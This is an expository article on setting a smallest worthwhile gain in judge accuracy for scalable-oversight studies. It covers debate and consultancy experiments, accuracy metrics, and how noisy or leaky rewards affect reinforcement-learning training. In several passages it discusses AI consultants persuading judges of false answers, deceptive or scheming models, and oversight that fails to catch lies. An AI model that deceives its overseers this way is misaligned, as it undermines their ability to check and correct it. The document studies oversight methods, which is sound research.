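# Choosing the Smallest Judge-Accuracy Improvement That Matters for Scalable Oversight

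## What a smallest worthwhile gain is and why an oversight study needs one

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided. Hardly anyone can tell whether a proof thousands of pages long is sound, or whether an economic policy is good, soon enough to use that verdict in training a system. Researchers usually propose giving people help from AI, then test whether it makes their verdicts more accurate. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could chat with an unreliable language-model assistant took two tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and a time-limited version of QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text. They did substantially better than both the model alone and their own unaided performance. Researchers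 running such studies rarely specify in advance how large an improvement would justify adopting the method.

The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the known correct answer, so experimenters can measure it only on questions they can already answer. Accuracy can also overstate a judge's ability. If nine answers in ten are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Discriminating power, written J, avoids this problem. It is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything has a J of zero.

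Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems answer the same question, then argue against each other in short, alternating statements until a judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems more capable than the people supervising them. One side's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The idea is that a judge can assess a debate between more capable systems, much as a novice at the board game Go who cannot pick the best move can still count the score once two strong players have finished a game.

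The one formal experiment in that paper used images of handwritten digits instead of language. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% after a debate. Part of this 29.5-point gain comes from a change of task, since the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but between only two after the debate. When the judge still had to choose among all ten after a debate, and the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit, accuracy was 74.4%, a gain of 15 points. Irving and colleagues took both results as evidence that honesty has an advantage, but a much smaller gain would also have supported that conclusion.

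In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, with no opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates how much the second debater adds to the judge's accuracy, while comparing debate with a judge working alone measures the effect of debate as a whole. The two comparisons can give quite different gains.

Amplification means combining many calls to a limited person or model to produce a more capable decision than any single call. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person assembles a final answer. The model trains on the assembled answers, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved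 model. At each stage, the person and the copies together are "modestly smarter" than the model alone. In tests on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. A hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiment left open whether people can split up real problems in this way, as the paper acknowledges.

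### The smallest gain that would change a decision

The smallest worthwhile gain is the smallest improvement over a named baseline that would change a decision. Statisticians call it the smallest effect size of interest. Unless a study names both the baseline and the decision, readers can't tell what "5 points better" is compared with or whether 5 points is enough. The smallest worthwhile gain can even be negative. For example, a company might accept slightly worse verdicts if it could replace a panel of experts with a far cheaper debate. Medical researchers similarly run "non-inferiority" trials to check that a new treatment is not noticeably worse than the old one.

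A gain is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large when the true gain is zero. With enough data, even trivial gains pass that test. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an invented example in which researchers tire people out by having them carry boxes and want to check that this doesn't affect their mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale is too small to matter, and they observe a drop of 0.32. With 200 people in each group, the data rule out both a difference of zero and a drop of half a point, so mood fell, but by too little to matter. With 15 people in each group, the same observed drop rules out neither.

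The smallest worthwhile gain is different from the smallest gain a study can detect, which depends on the study's size and error rates and not on what the gain is for. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends calculating the smallest observed effect that could reach statistical significance, so that researchers can ask whether an effect of that size is plausible.

Suppose a judge gets 292 of 400 verdicts right without debate and 308 of 400 right with it. Accuracy rises from 73% to 77%, a gain of 4 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2 to +10 (own calculation, treating verdicts as independent). In a study of this size, an observed gain must be about 6 points to be statistically significant, and the true gain must be 8 or 9 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. These figures don't show whether a gain of 4 points is worth having.

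If a laboratory would adopt debate for a gain of 3 points, the result is inconclusive, because the true gain could be zero or three times what the laboratory needs. If the laboratory would adopt debate only for a gain of 12 points, the same data are an informative negative, because the interval excludes 12 and the laboratory can stop. "Not significant" describes both cases equally well. If nobody has chosen the smallest worthwhile gain beforehand, a supporter of debate can call the result promising, a sceptic can call it a failure, and the data can't show who is right.

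### How medicine and psychology choose the number

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and they call the threshold the minimal clinically important difference. One way to find it, which statisticians call the anchor method, is to tie an abstract score to a judgement that patients find easy to make. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people with lower-back pain who mark its intensity on a 100 mm line. They begin to call themselves "slightly better" instead of "equal" when the mark has moved by about 9 mm.

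In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) worked with funders, researchers and patient representatives to recommend how randomised trials should choose a target difference, meaning the difference a trial should reliably detect. They say that in a definitive trial, at least one stakeholder group (patients, clinicians, regulators or funders) must consider that difference important. They treat whether the difference is realistic as a separate question about evidence. The target may also be larger than the smallest important difference if a larger effect is plausible or if clinicians would need one to change their practice. They observe that many trials seem to have chosen their target for convenience or to fit their budget.

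Psychologists came to the subject later, largely because of their trouble with null results. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a single psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant test. To run an equivalence test, researchers must first choose the smallest effect of interest. They then check whether the data can rule out effects that large or larger. If so, they may claim that any effect is too small to matter.

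The textbook chapter describes several ways to set the smallest worthwhile gain. A theory sometimes implies one. For example, researchers who thought that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of the cycle, as a signal to men, needed to find a change that men could see. The change they found was real but too faint for the naked eye, so the hypothesis failed. Costs can also imply one. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation and a preventive programme costs $20 a year, the programme must prevent at least half a day of irritation a year to be worth the money.

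Not all of this carries over to oversight. The anchor method has no obvious counterpart, because nobody feels an improvement in a judge's accuracy the way a patient feels less pain, although one could ask the people who would rely on the verdicts how large an improvement would change their minds. Theory and cost look more promising, because a training scheme may need verdicts of a certain quality to work at all, and the cost of judging can be weighed against the errors it prevents.

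### Why conventions and earlier results are poor substitutes

When researchers struggle to justify a smallest worthwhile gain, they often use a conventional number instead. The most common source is Jacob Cohen's labels for standardised effects, where 0.2 is "small", 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large". Cook and colleagues would use these only as a last resort. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, such as verdicts, they translate a small effect into an odds ratio of about 1.44, meaning that the odds of a correct verdict rise by 44%. This would raise a judge who starts at 50% accuracy to 59%, and one who starts at 95% to about 96.5% (own calculation from their odds ratio). Gains of 9 points and 1.5 points are therefore both labelled "small", regardless of what the verdicts are for. Yet the second gain removes almost a third of the judge's errors, which could matter a great deal where errors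 have serious consequences.

Earlier results from the same field are evidence about what gain to expect, but they don't establish what gain would be enough. A researcher who took the 29.5-point gain from the digit experiment as the standard would dismiss a 10-point gain on real questions that might be worth having. Published gains also tend to be too large, because small studies are noisy and journals favour significant results. In *Sample Size Justification*, another chapter of his textbook, Lakens plans a follow-up study based on a result of the kind found in the literature. The study needs 17 people in each group if the result is taken at face value, but 73 if it is corrected on the assumption that only significant results are published. The DELTA2 guidance warns that pilot studies are typically too small to show even what difference is realistic.

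A third shortcut is to base the smallest worthwhile gain on the budget. Lakens suggested in 2017 that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a limit could use the smallest effect that their resources let them study reliably. This is honest, because researchers with too little funding have to admit that they could rule out only enormous effects, but it also makes the "effect of interest" larger for poorer laboratories. The temptation to choose a larger target is strong because halving the target difference in a standard two-group trial quadruples the number of participants, so going from 12 points to 3 takes about sixteen times as many. Lakens added that a bound chosen this way does not entitle anyone to call an effect too small to matter to other people.

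### Worth using, worth researching, and how far apart the answers are

"Worthwhile" can refer to using a method or to researching it further. A method is worth using if, at its current accuracy, its advantage over the best available alternative justifies the resources it requires. It is worth researching further if another study has a large enough chance of changing what somebody does to justify running it. Statisticians treat the decision about further research as a value-of-information problem. Lakens's chapter describes the value of information as notoriously hard to calculate but implicit in nearly every choice of sample size.

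A gain can justify more research without justifying adoption, and the reverse is also possible. A 2-point gain with weak debaters may be useless in practice but still justify the next experiment if there is reason to think stronger debaters would widen it. If a gain is so large that everyone will adopt the method regardless, another study would have little effect on that decision. Most early results in oversight justify only further research. For example, Anthropic presented its chat experiment as an encouraging sign that the problem can be studied with present models, which is a much weaker claim than that anyone should supervise a model by chatting with an unreliable assistant.

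For use in practice, existing arguments imply very different values for the smallest worthwhile gain. Some imply that almost any advantage will do, because a scheme with many steps can build on it. Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, needs several copies of a model working together to do better than one copy alone, and they set no minimum for how much better. Other arguments imply that a judge who is right 99% of the time is not nearly good enough, since a system that makes a million decisions at that rate gets 10,000 of them wrong, and one may be enough to do lasting harm. Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' own ability would limit debate in practice, but they did not say where the threshold lies. They also warned that lies which succeed "could be disastrous". The first kind of argument assumes that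 later steps can make up for an error, and the second assumes that nothing will, so a required gain worked out for one situation may be badly wrong for the other.

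## Choosing the use, the comparison and the unit of measurement

Anyone choosing a smallest worthwhile gain must first decide what the verdicts are for, what the judge would do without the method, and how to measure the difference. Each of these choices can make the same data look like a large or small gain.

### What the verdicts are for

A judge's verdict may settle a single decision. For example, someone asks a model whether a contract is enforceable, questions it about its reasoning, and then accepts or rejects the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to consultancy. The relevant measure is how often the person is right on the questions that come up in practice, and the harm from each mistake depends on what was at stake in that decision.

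Much oversight research is aimed at training instead. The judge's verdicts become rewards, and the model adjusts to thousands of them, so consistent mistakes matter much more than isolated ones. It also matters which way the judge errs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds a reward. In their tests on programming problems and grid puzzles, debate helped some judges and not others, and where it helped, it mostly stopped them from endorsing wrong answers.

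A verdict can also be one step in a long chain, as in iterated amplification. The important questions are then how often a step goes wrong and whether later steps catch the error. A judge may also screen outputs for the rare dangerous one. Because almost all the outputs are harmless, the judge can be right nearly all the time and still miss every dangerous one.

A method can help with one of these uses but not another. If debate makes judges more suspicious, they will catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. A team screening for dangers would probably welcome that, but a person with one decision to make might be no better off.

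### Debate's gain depends on the baseline

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an initial verdict, went through three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions, two copies of the model debated. In others, a single copy acted as a consultant and argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes each.

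Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, which is the 10-point advantage that Rahman and colleagues emphasise. But the debate judges were right 63.2% of the time before they heard any arguments, so debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 points. The consultancy judges started at 61.4%, so their accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Debate's advantage is therefore about 8 points when each group is measured from its own starting point (own calculation).

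All three figures are correct. Hearing a debate improves people's accuracy by 6.9 points over their prior belief and by 10 points over consultancy, in which they hear one advocate who is wrong half the time. If a laboratory has decided that it needs an improvement of 8 points, then on these estimates debate passes when the baseline is consultancy but fails when it is the judge's prior belief.

The choice of comparison also affects which judges seem to benefit. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views most, because it beat consultancy by 15.2 points in that group and by 4.7 among sceptics. Yet debate raised both groups by about 7 points from where they started. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points worse and sceptical judges 5 points better. A reader who looked only at the gap between debate and consultancy would credit debate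 with a difference that comes almost entirely from consultancy.

A judge's prior belief is a convenient baseline because each judge is compared with themselves. But it isn't quite the same as the judge answering alone, because someone with 11 minutes and no AI might reconsider or look the claim up. Rahman and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 6.9 points may come from time spent thinking.

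Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and included a judge answering alone as a comparison. Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge alone, debate clearly helped most judges only on reading tasks, where the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where everyone had the same information, it helped a little or not at all. Even on the reading tasks, debate helped the judges less than giving them the article did.

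People who receive an AI's answer can also accept it without checking. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after chatting with a language model, a gain of 16 points. But the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done 4 points better by copying them. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent up to about 20 minutes researching each answer online and were still right only 73% to 74% of the time, while the model was again right 75% of the time.

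Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Anthropic's chat experiment, in which people assisted by the model had scored higher than both the model alone and their own unaided scores. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This would produce a gain over both baselines even if nobody evaluated the model's arguments, and the gain would shrink as models came to know everything their judges know.

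### Consultants who must defend wrong answers

Most debate experiments use assigned-side consultancy as the baseline, and several researchers object that it is too easy to beat. An AI that must defend wrong answers half the time will mislead judges more often than one that usually tells them what it believes. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes their own baseline weak. Elasky and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the consultant defend its own answer and the critic agree or disagree with it.

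Roger proposed that version of consultancy in *Open consultancy* (2024). The AI chooses a side, argues for it, and earns more reward the more it convinces the judge. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, this reward pushes even a scheming AI towards the truth. Roger adds that ordinary training on human feedback already looks much like this, so a laboratory deciding whether to switch to debate should compare debate with open consultancy.

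Two commenters on the post defend the older baseline. One, a debate researcher, explains that the even split was meant to measure how much information each method gives the judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90% without supervising anything, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a bad one. The other commenter doubts that the truth is easier to argue for when nobody argues back. He says he could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one would accept it.

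Kenton and colleagues' results partly support both replies. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. But judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so J would be near zero however accurate their verdicts looked. In debates, the judges caught many more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers, so overall accuracy often didn't improve.

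The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt debate should compare it with open consultancy, because that is closer to what it would otherwise do. Researchers who want to know what an opponent adds can reasonably use consultancy with an assigned side, as long as they don't present the gain as a reason to adopt debate.

### Scoring the incentive to be honest

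*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to make AI systems honest. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer, so OpenTrust would score better than protocols with weak judges, although it involves no oversight.

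Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what an AI earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p_false is the probability it gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For OpenTrust the difference is zero, because a lying AI is rewarded as much as an honest one.

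In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score to avoid infinities. Their formula then gives 2 × (p_true − p_false), which is twice J for a judge who gives yes-or-no verdicts (own calculation). On 100 school mathematics problems with one small model as judge, debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.235 and consultancy about 0.3. When these scores are halved to match the scale of J, debate is about 0.5 ahead of consultancy but only about 0.08 ahead of the judge alone. The smaller gap may be noise, given so few questions.

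The measure is useful for comparing training methods because it does not require guessing how often a consultant would lie. It still relies on the assumption that models told to lie are as persuasive as models that choose to lie. It also does not show how often the final verdicts are right, which a person making a decision needs to know.

### Ten points can mean different things

Increases in judge accuracy from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both gains of 10 percentage points. The first cuts errors per 100 verdicts from 50 to 40, a factor of 1.25, and the second cuts them from 11 to 1, a factor of 11. If every error does the same harm and nothing else depends on the error rate, the two gains are equally valuable, since each prevents 10 errors per 100 verdicts.

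In a chain of ten independent steps that must all be right, the value of a ten-point gain in per-step accuracy depends heavily on the starting accuracy. Going from 89% to 99% per step raises the chance of success from 31% to 90%, while going from 50% to 60% raises it from 0.1% to 0.6% (own calculation).

Accuracy has the further weakness that a judge who accepts everything scores 95% when 95% of the answers are correct. J and a close relative, balanced accuracy, both correct for this:

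J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

balanced accuracy = (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

That judge has a J of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A gain of 10 points in balanced accuracy is a gain of 0.20 in J, so a study must state which measure it uses. When exactly half the answers are correct, balanced accuracy and ordinary accuracy are equal.

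The COVID-19 study reports enough detail to work out J. Judges sided with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a J of 0.21. For debate, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.40, because one side is always right and the other is always wrong. The debate judges' prior beliefs had a J of 0.26 (own calculations from the figures of Rahman and colleagues).

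*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) favours these measures for choosing between judges. In one example, two judges check 1,000 model responses, 83 of which break a rule. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. A judge that passed every response would be more accurate than either, at 92%, but would catch no violations.

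Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, but J fixes how much each type of error counts. With 83 violations among 1,000 responses, one missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four per extra catch, so a team that considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm would do better with B (own calculations). When the relative harm of the two errors is known, it is better to use it directly.

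J can also change when the wrong answers become harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at catching a consultant's own mistakes than at catching wrong answers assigned at random, probably because AI systems make their own mistakes on harder questions. A J measured with assigned wrong answers may therefore be too high.

### How much of the gap a method closes

Some researchers express a gain as a share of the largest gain available:

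performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Their baseline was the weak model's performance, and their ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. A value of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, and 1 means the method reaches the ceiling.

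With a ceiling of 100%, the measure is the share of errors removed, which is 20% for a rise from 50% to 60% and 91% for a rise from 89% to 99%. But the choice of ceiling can matter more than the method. The people who went from 55% to 71% by chatting with a model closed 80% of the gap if the ceiling is the model's 75%, and 36% if it is 100% (own calculations).

The measure also becomes erratic when the baseline and ceiling are close, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the baseline exceeds the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on plain accuracy because differences in the recovered gap between weak models were not informative. The recovered gap works best as a supplement, where researchers have a ceiling they trust, such as the accuracy of a judge who can read the whole article.

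### Matching the use, baseline and unit

The pairings below follow from what each user would do without the method and which errors would hurt them. For screening, the comparison should hold the number of false alarms fixed, since any judge can miss fewer dangerous outputs by flagging more.

| Use of the verdicts | Suitable baseline | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a person on one decision | The person answering alone with the same time, or accepting the AI's answer unchecked, whichever is more accurate | Percentage points of accuracy on the usual mix of questions |
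| Supplying rewards for training | Consultancy where the AI chooses its side | J, with both error rates reported |
| One step in a long chain | The same step without the method | Errors per step, and the factor by which they fall |
| Screening for rare dangerous outputs | The existing screen, at the same number of false alarms | Share of dangerous outputs missed |
| Research into what an opponent adds | Consultancy with an assigned side, and the judge alone | J or balanced accuracy, with the gap recovered if there is a trusted ceiling |

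## The gain required when a judge's verdicts train a model

When a judge's verdicts train a model, scattered errors partly cancel, so a judge who is often wrong can still improve the model. The smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy therefore depends on how much a more accurate judge improves the trained model, which may not be proportional to the gain in accuracy.

### How verdicts become rewards

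In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that received higher rewards. The simplest way to use a judge is to give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In the widely used method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

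Most research on faulty rewards uses a program as the judge, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code. This lets experimenters corrupt the verdicts by a known amount during training and still score the trained model with the uncorrupted verdicts. The same mathematics applies to any judge who answers yes or no.

### Why the sign of J matters most

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether wrong verdicts change where training ends up or only how fast it gets there. They sort the possible answers to a question into good and bad, and write p for the share of the model's answers that are bad. The judge has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers it rejects. Discriminating power follows from them:

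J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

On average, a good answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a bad one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so a good answer's advantage in training is J/σ. Training can use that advantage only if the model produces both good and bad answers to compare. Rad and colleagues show that p then changes at the rate

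dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The equation describes the average course of training when steps are small.

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some good answers and some bad ones, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero, however noisy the verdicts are. If J is zero, the verdicts favor neither kind of answer, and the model drifts. If J is negative, bad answers get more reward than good ones and eventually replace them.

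The equation also shows that no judge can help if the model never produces a good answer. In that case p stays at 1, because there are no good answers to reward. Progress is very slow when good answers are rare. With a judge who is right 75% of the time on good and bad answers alike, the share of good answers grows more than 500 times as fast on a question the model gets right half the time as on one it gets right 1% of the time (own calculation). A laboratory should check that the model produces good answers often enough before it pays for a better judge.

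Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They took the true verdicts from unit tests and flipped them at random to produce a chosen J. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
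|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Here, training with a judge at J = −0.1 ruined the model, while training with one at J = 0, which is 5 points higher in balanced accuracy, left it about as good as before training. Raising J from 0.7 to 1 adds 15 points of balanced accuracy but improved the trained model by only 2.2 points.

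The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting bad answers does more harm than rejecting good ones. Their equation predicts this only for questions that the model usually gets wrong. On those questions, a judge who accepts few answers produces rewards that vary less, so J/σ is larger. The prediction reverses once the model gets a question right more than half the time (own calculation). In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate made judges catch more wrong answers but reject more correct ones. Even if J stayed the same, that shift could speed up training on hard questions and slow it down on easy ones.

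### What five more points of accuracy buy

Consider a judge who errs at random and equally often on good and bad answers. The judge's accuracy is then (1 + J)/2, so 55% accuracy means a J of 0.1. For the late stage of training, when few bad answers remain, Rad and colleagues derive the approximation

p ≈ √(false-negative rate × (1 − false-negative rate)) / (η × J × t)

The time needed to reduce bad answers to a given small share is therefore proportional to √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)) / J. The table gives that time relative to the time needed with a judge of 90% accuracy (own calculations).

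| Judge accuracy | J | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 67 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 13 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 6.5 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Raising judge accuracy from 55% to 60% cuts training time about 2.0-fold, because J doubles. Going from 90% to 95% cuts it about 1.5-fold. J hardly rises, but the judge rejects half as many good answers, so the rewards vary less and J/σ grows. Gains in the middle of the range help least. Going from 70% to 75% cuts the time only 1.3-fold. The benefit at the top depends on GRPO dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits that step, and under the same equation, going from 90% to 95% would then save just 11% of the time (own calculation).

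In this model, training works only if J is above zero, and raising J further makes training faster. A laboratory whose judge has a J of 0.5 could in principle keep that judge and train for longer. Rad and colleagues estimate that it would need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. Their equation gives a similar ratio for the early stage, where cutting the share of bad answers from 50% to 20% takes about 2.1 times as long, but cutting it from 50% to 1% takes almost five times as long (own calculations, assuming equal error rates on good and bad answers). A better judge therefore matters more to a laboratory that needs a very reliable model.

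They acknowledge that their experiment ended too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, slower learning means a worse model. Between a J of 0 and a J of 1, the share of problems solved rose by 7.4 points while balanced accuracy rose by 50. Each extra point in the share of problems solved therefore required the judge's balanced accuracy to rise by roughly 7 points (own calculation). On these figures, if the smallest model improvement a laboratory would pay for is 2 points, it would need a judge with balanced accuracy about 14 points higher.

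### When random errors lower the final result

Training often includes a KL penalty for moving far from the original model. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiment, and including it changes the conclusion. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with the penalty, random errors leave the model strictly worse than it would be without them, however long training runs. The model still improves on its starting point as long as J is positive, but noisy verdicts weaken the pull towards correct answers, which has to balance the penalty's pull back towards the original model. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same kind of balance once they add the penalty.

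The strength of the penalty determines how much this matters. If a model starts out right half the time and the penalty weight in El Mansouri and colleagues' formula is 0.1, the model ends up right 88% of the time under a 55%-accurate judge and 98% under a 60%-accurate one, so a better judge can add little. With a weight of 1, it ends up right 88% of the time under a 90%-accurate judge and 96% under a 95%-accurate one (own calculations, with equal error rates on good and bad answers). Under this heavier penalty, those 5 extra points of judge accuracy add 8 points to the finished model's accuracy, and no amount of extra training can make up for a less accurate judge.

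Experiments with random errors have given widely varying results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty. It reports that random reward flips in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Part of that drop may come from an unusual training set-up, because restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points.

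Lv and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Evidently, a positive J doesn't guarantee that every model will learn.

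The way errors cluster also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models on short Python problems and compared several kinds of noise. When it reversed the test results for all of a question's answers at once, the trained model scored within 1 point of the clean baseline with 20% of questions reversed, and lost about 2 points with 30%. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the score by about 2 points by the end of training. Reversing all of a question's results exactly reverses the training signal from that question, so occasional reversals leave the average signal pointing in the right direction. Individual errors also distort the comparisons among a question's answers. Most of these results come from one or two runs per setting.

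That paper's title claims more than its intervals support. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. On this evidence, a laboratory that could tolerate a loss of 3 points could accept that noise, but, as Plesner and colleagues themselves point out, one that could tolerate a loss of only 1 point could not yet tell whether the noise is acceptable.

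### Errors that persist on the same question

Random flips poorly imitate a judge who misunderstands a question, because that judge will make the same mistake each time the question comes up. A wrong answer key also repeats its mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were correct. After removing these, they trained a Qwen mathematics model on answer keys, varying the share that were wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

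Real mistakes by human annotators did comparable damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries, and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. None of the adjusted training algorithms they tried on the mathematics data made up for wrong answer keys.

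On a question with a wrong key, the judge rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so J for that question is negative. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, which treats each question separately, the model should get steadily worse on those questions. The loss was only 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong, which suggests that models carry over what they learn from the correctly judged questions. In practice, therefore, training doesn't need a positive J on every question, though the questions where J is negative still do some harm.

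### A better test suite that bought almost nothing

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of persistent errors in tests that people use for training. MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Among an untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, about 15% failed the extended ones. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 tasks with rewards from either the original or the extended tests, keeping everything else the same, and did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

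Zhang decided before collecting any data that the leaky original tests would count as harmless on average if they lowered performance on held-out problems by less than 1.5 points. They lowered it by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75, so they met this criterion.

The margin was generous, however. Training improved the model by only about 2 points on the same held-out problems, whichever tests supplied the rewards (own calculation from Zhang's figures for two sets of problems), so a loss just inside the margin would have cancelled most of that improvement. The loss could still be as large as the upper limit of 0.75 points, which is about a third of the improvement.

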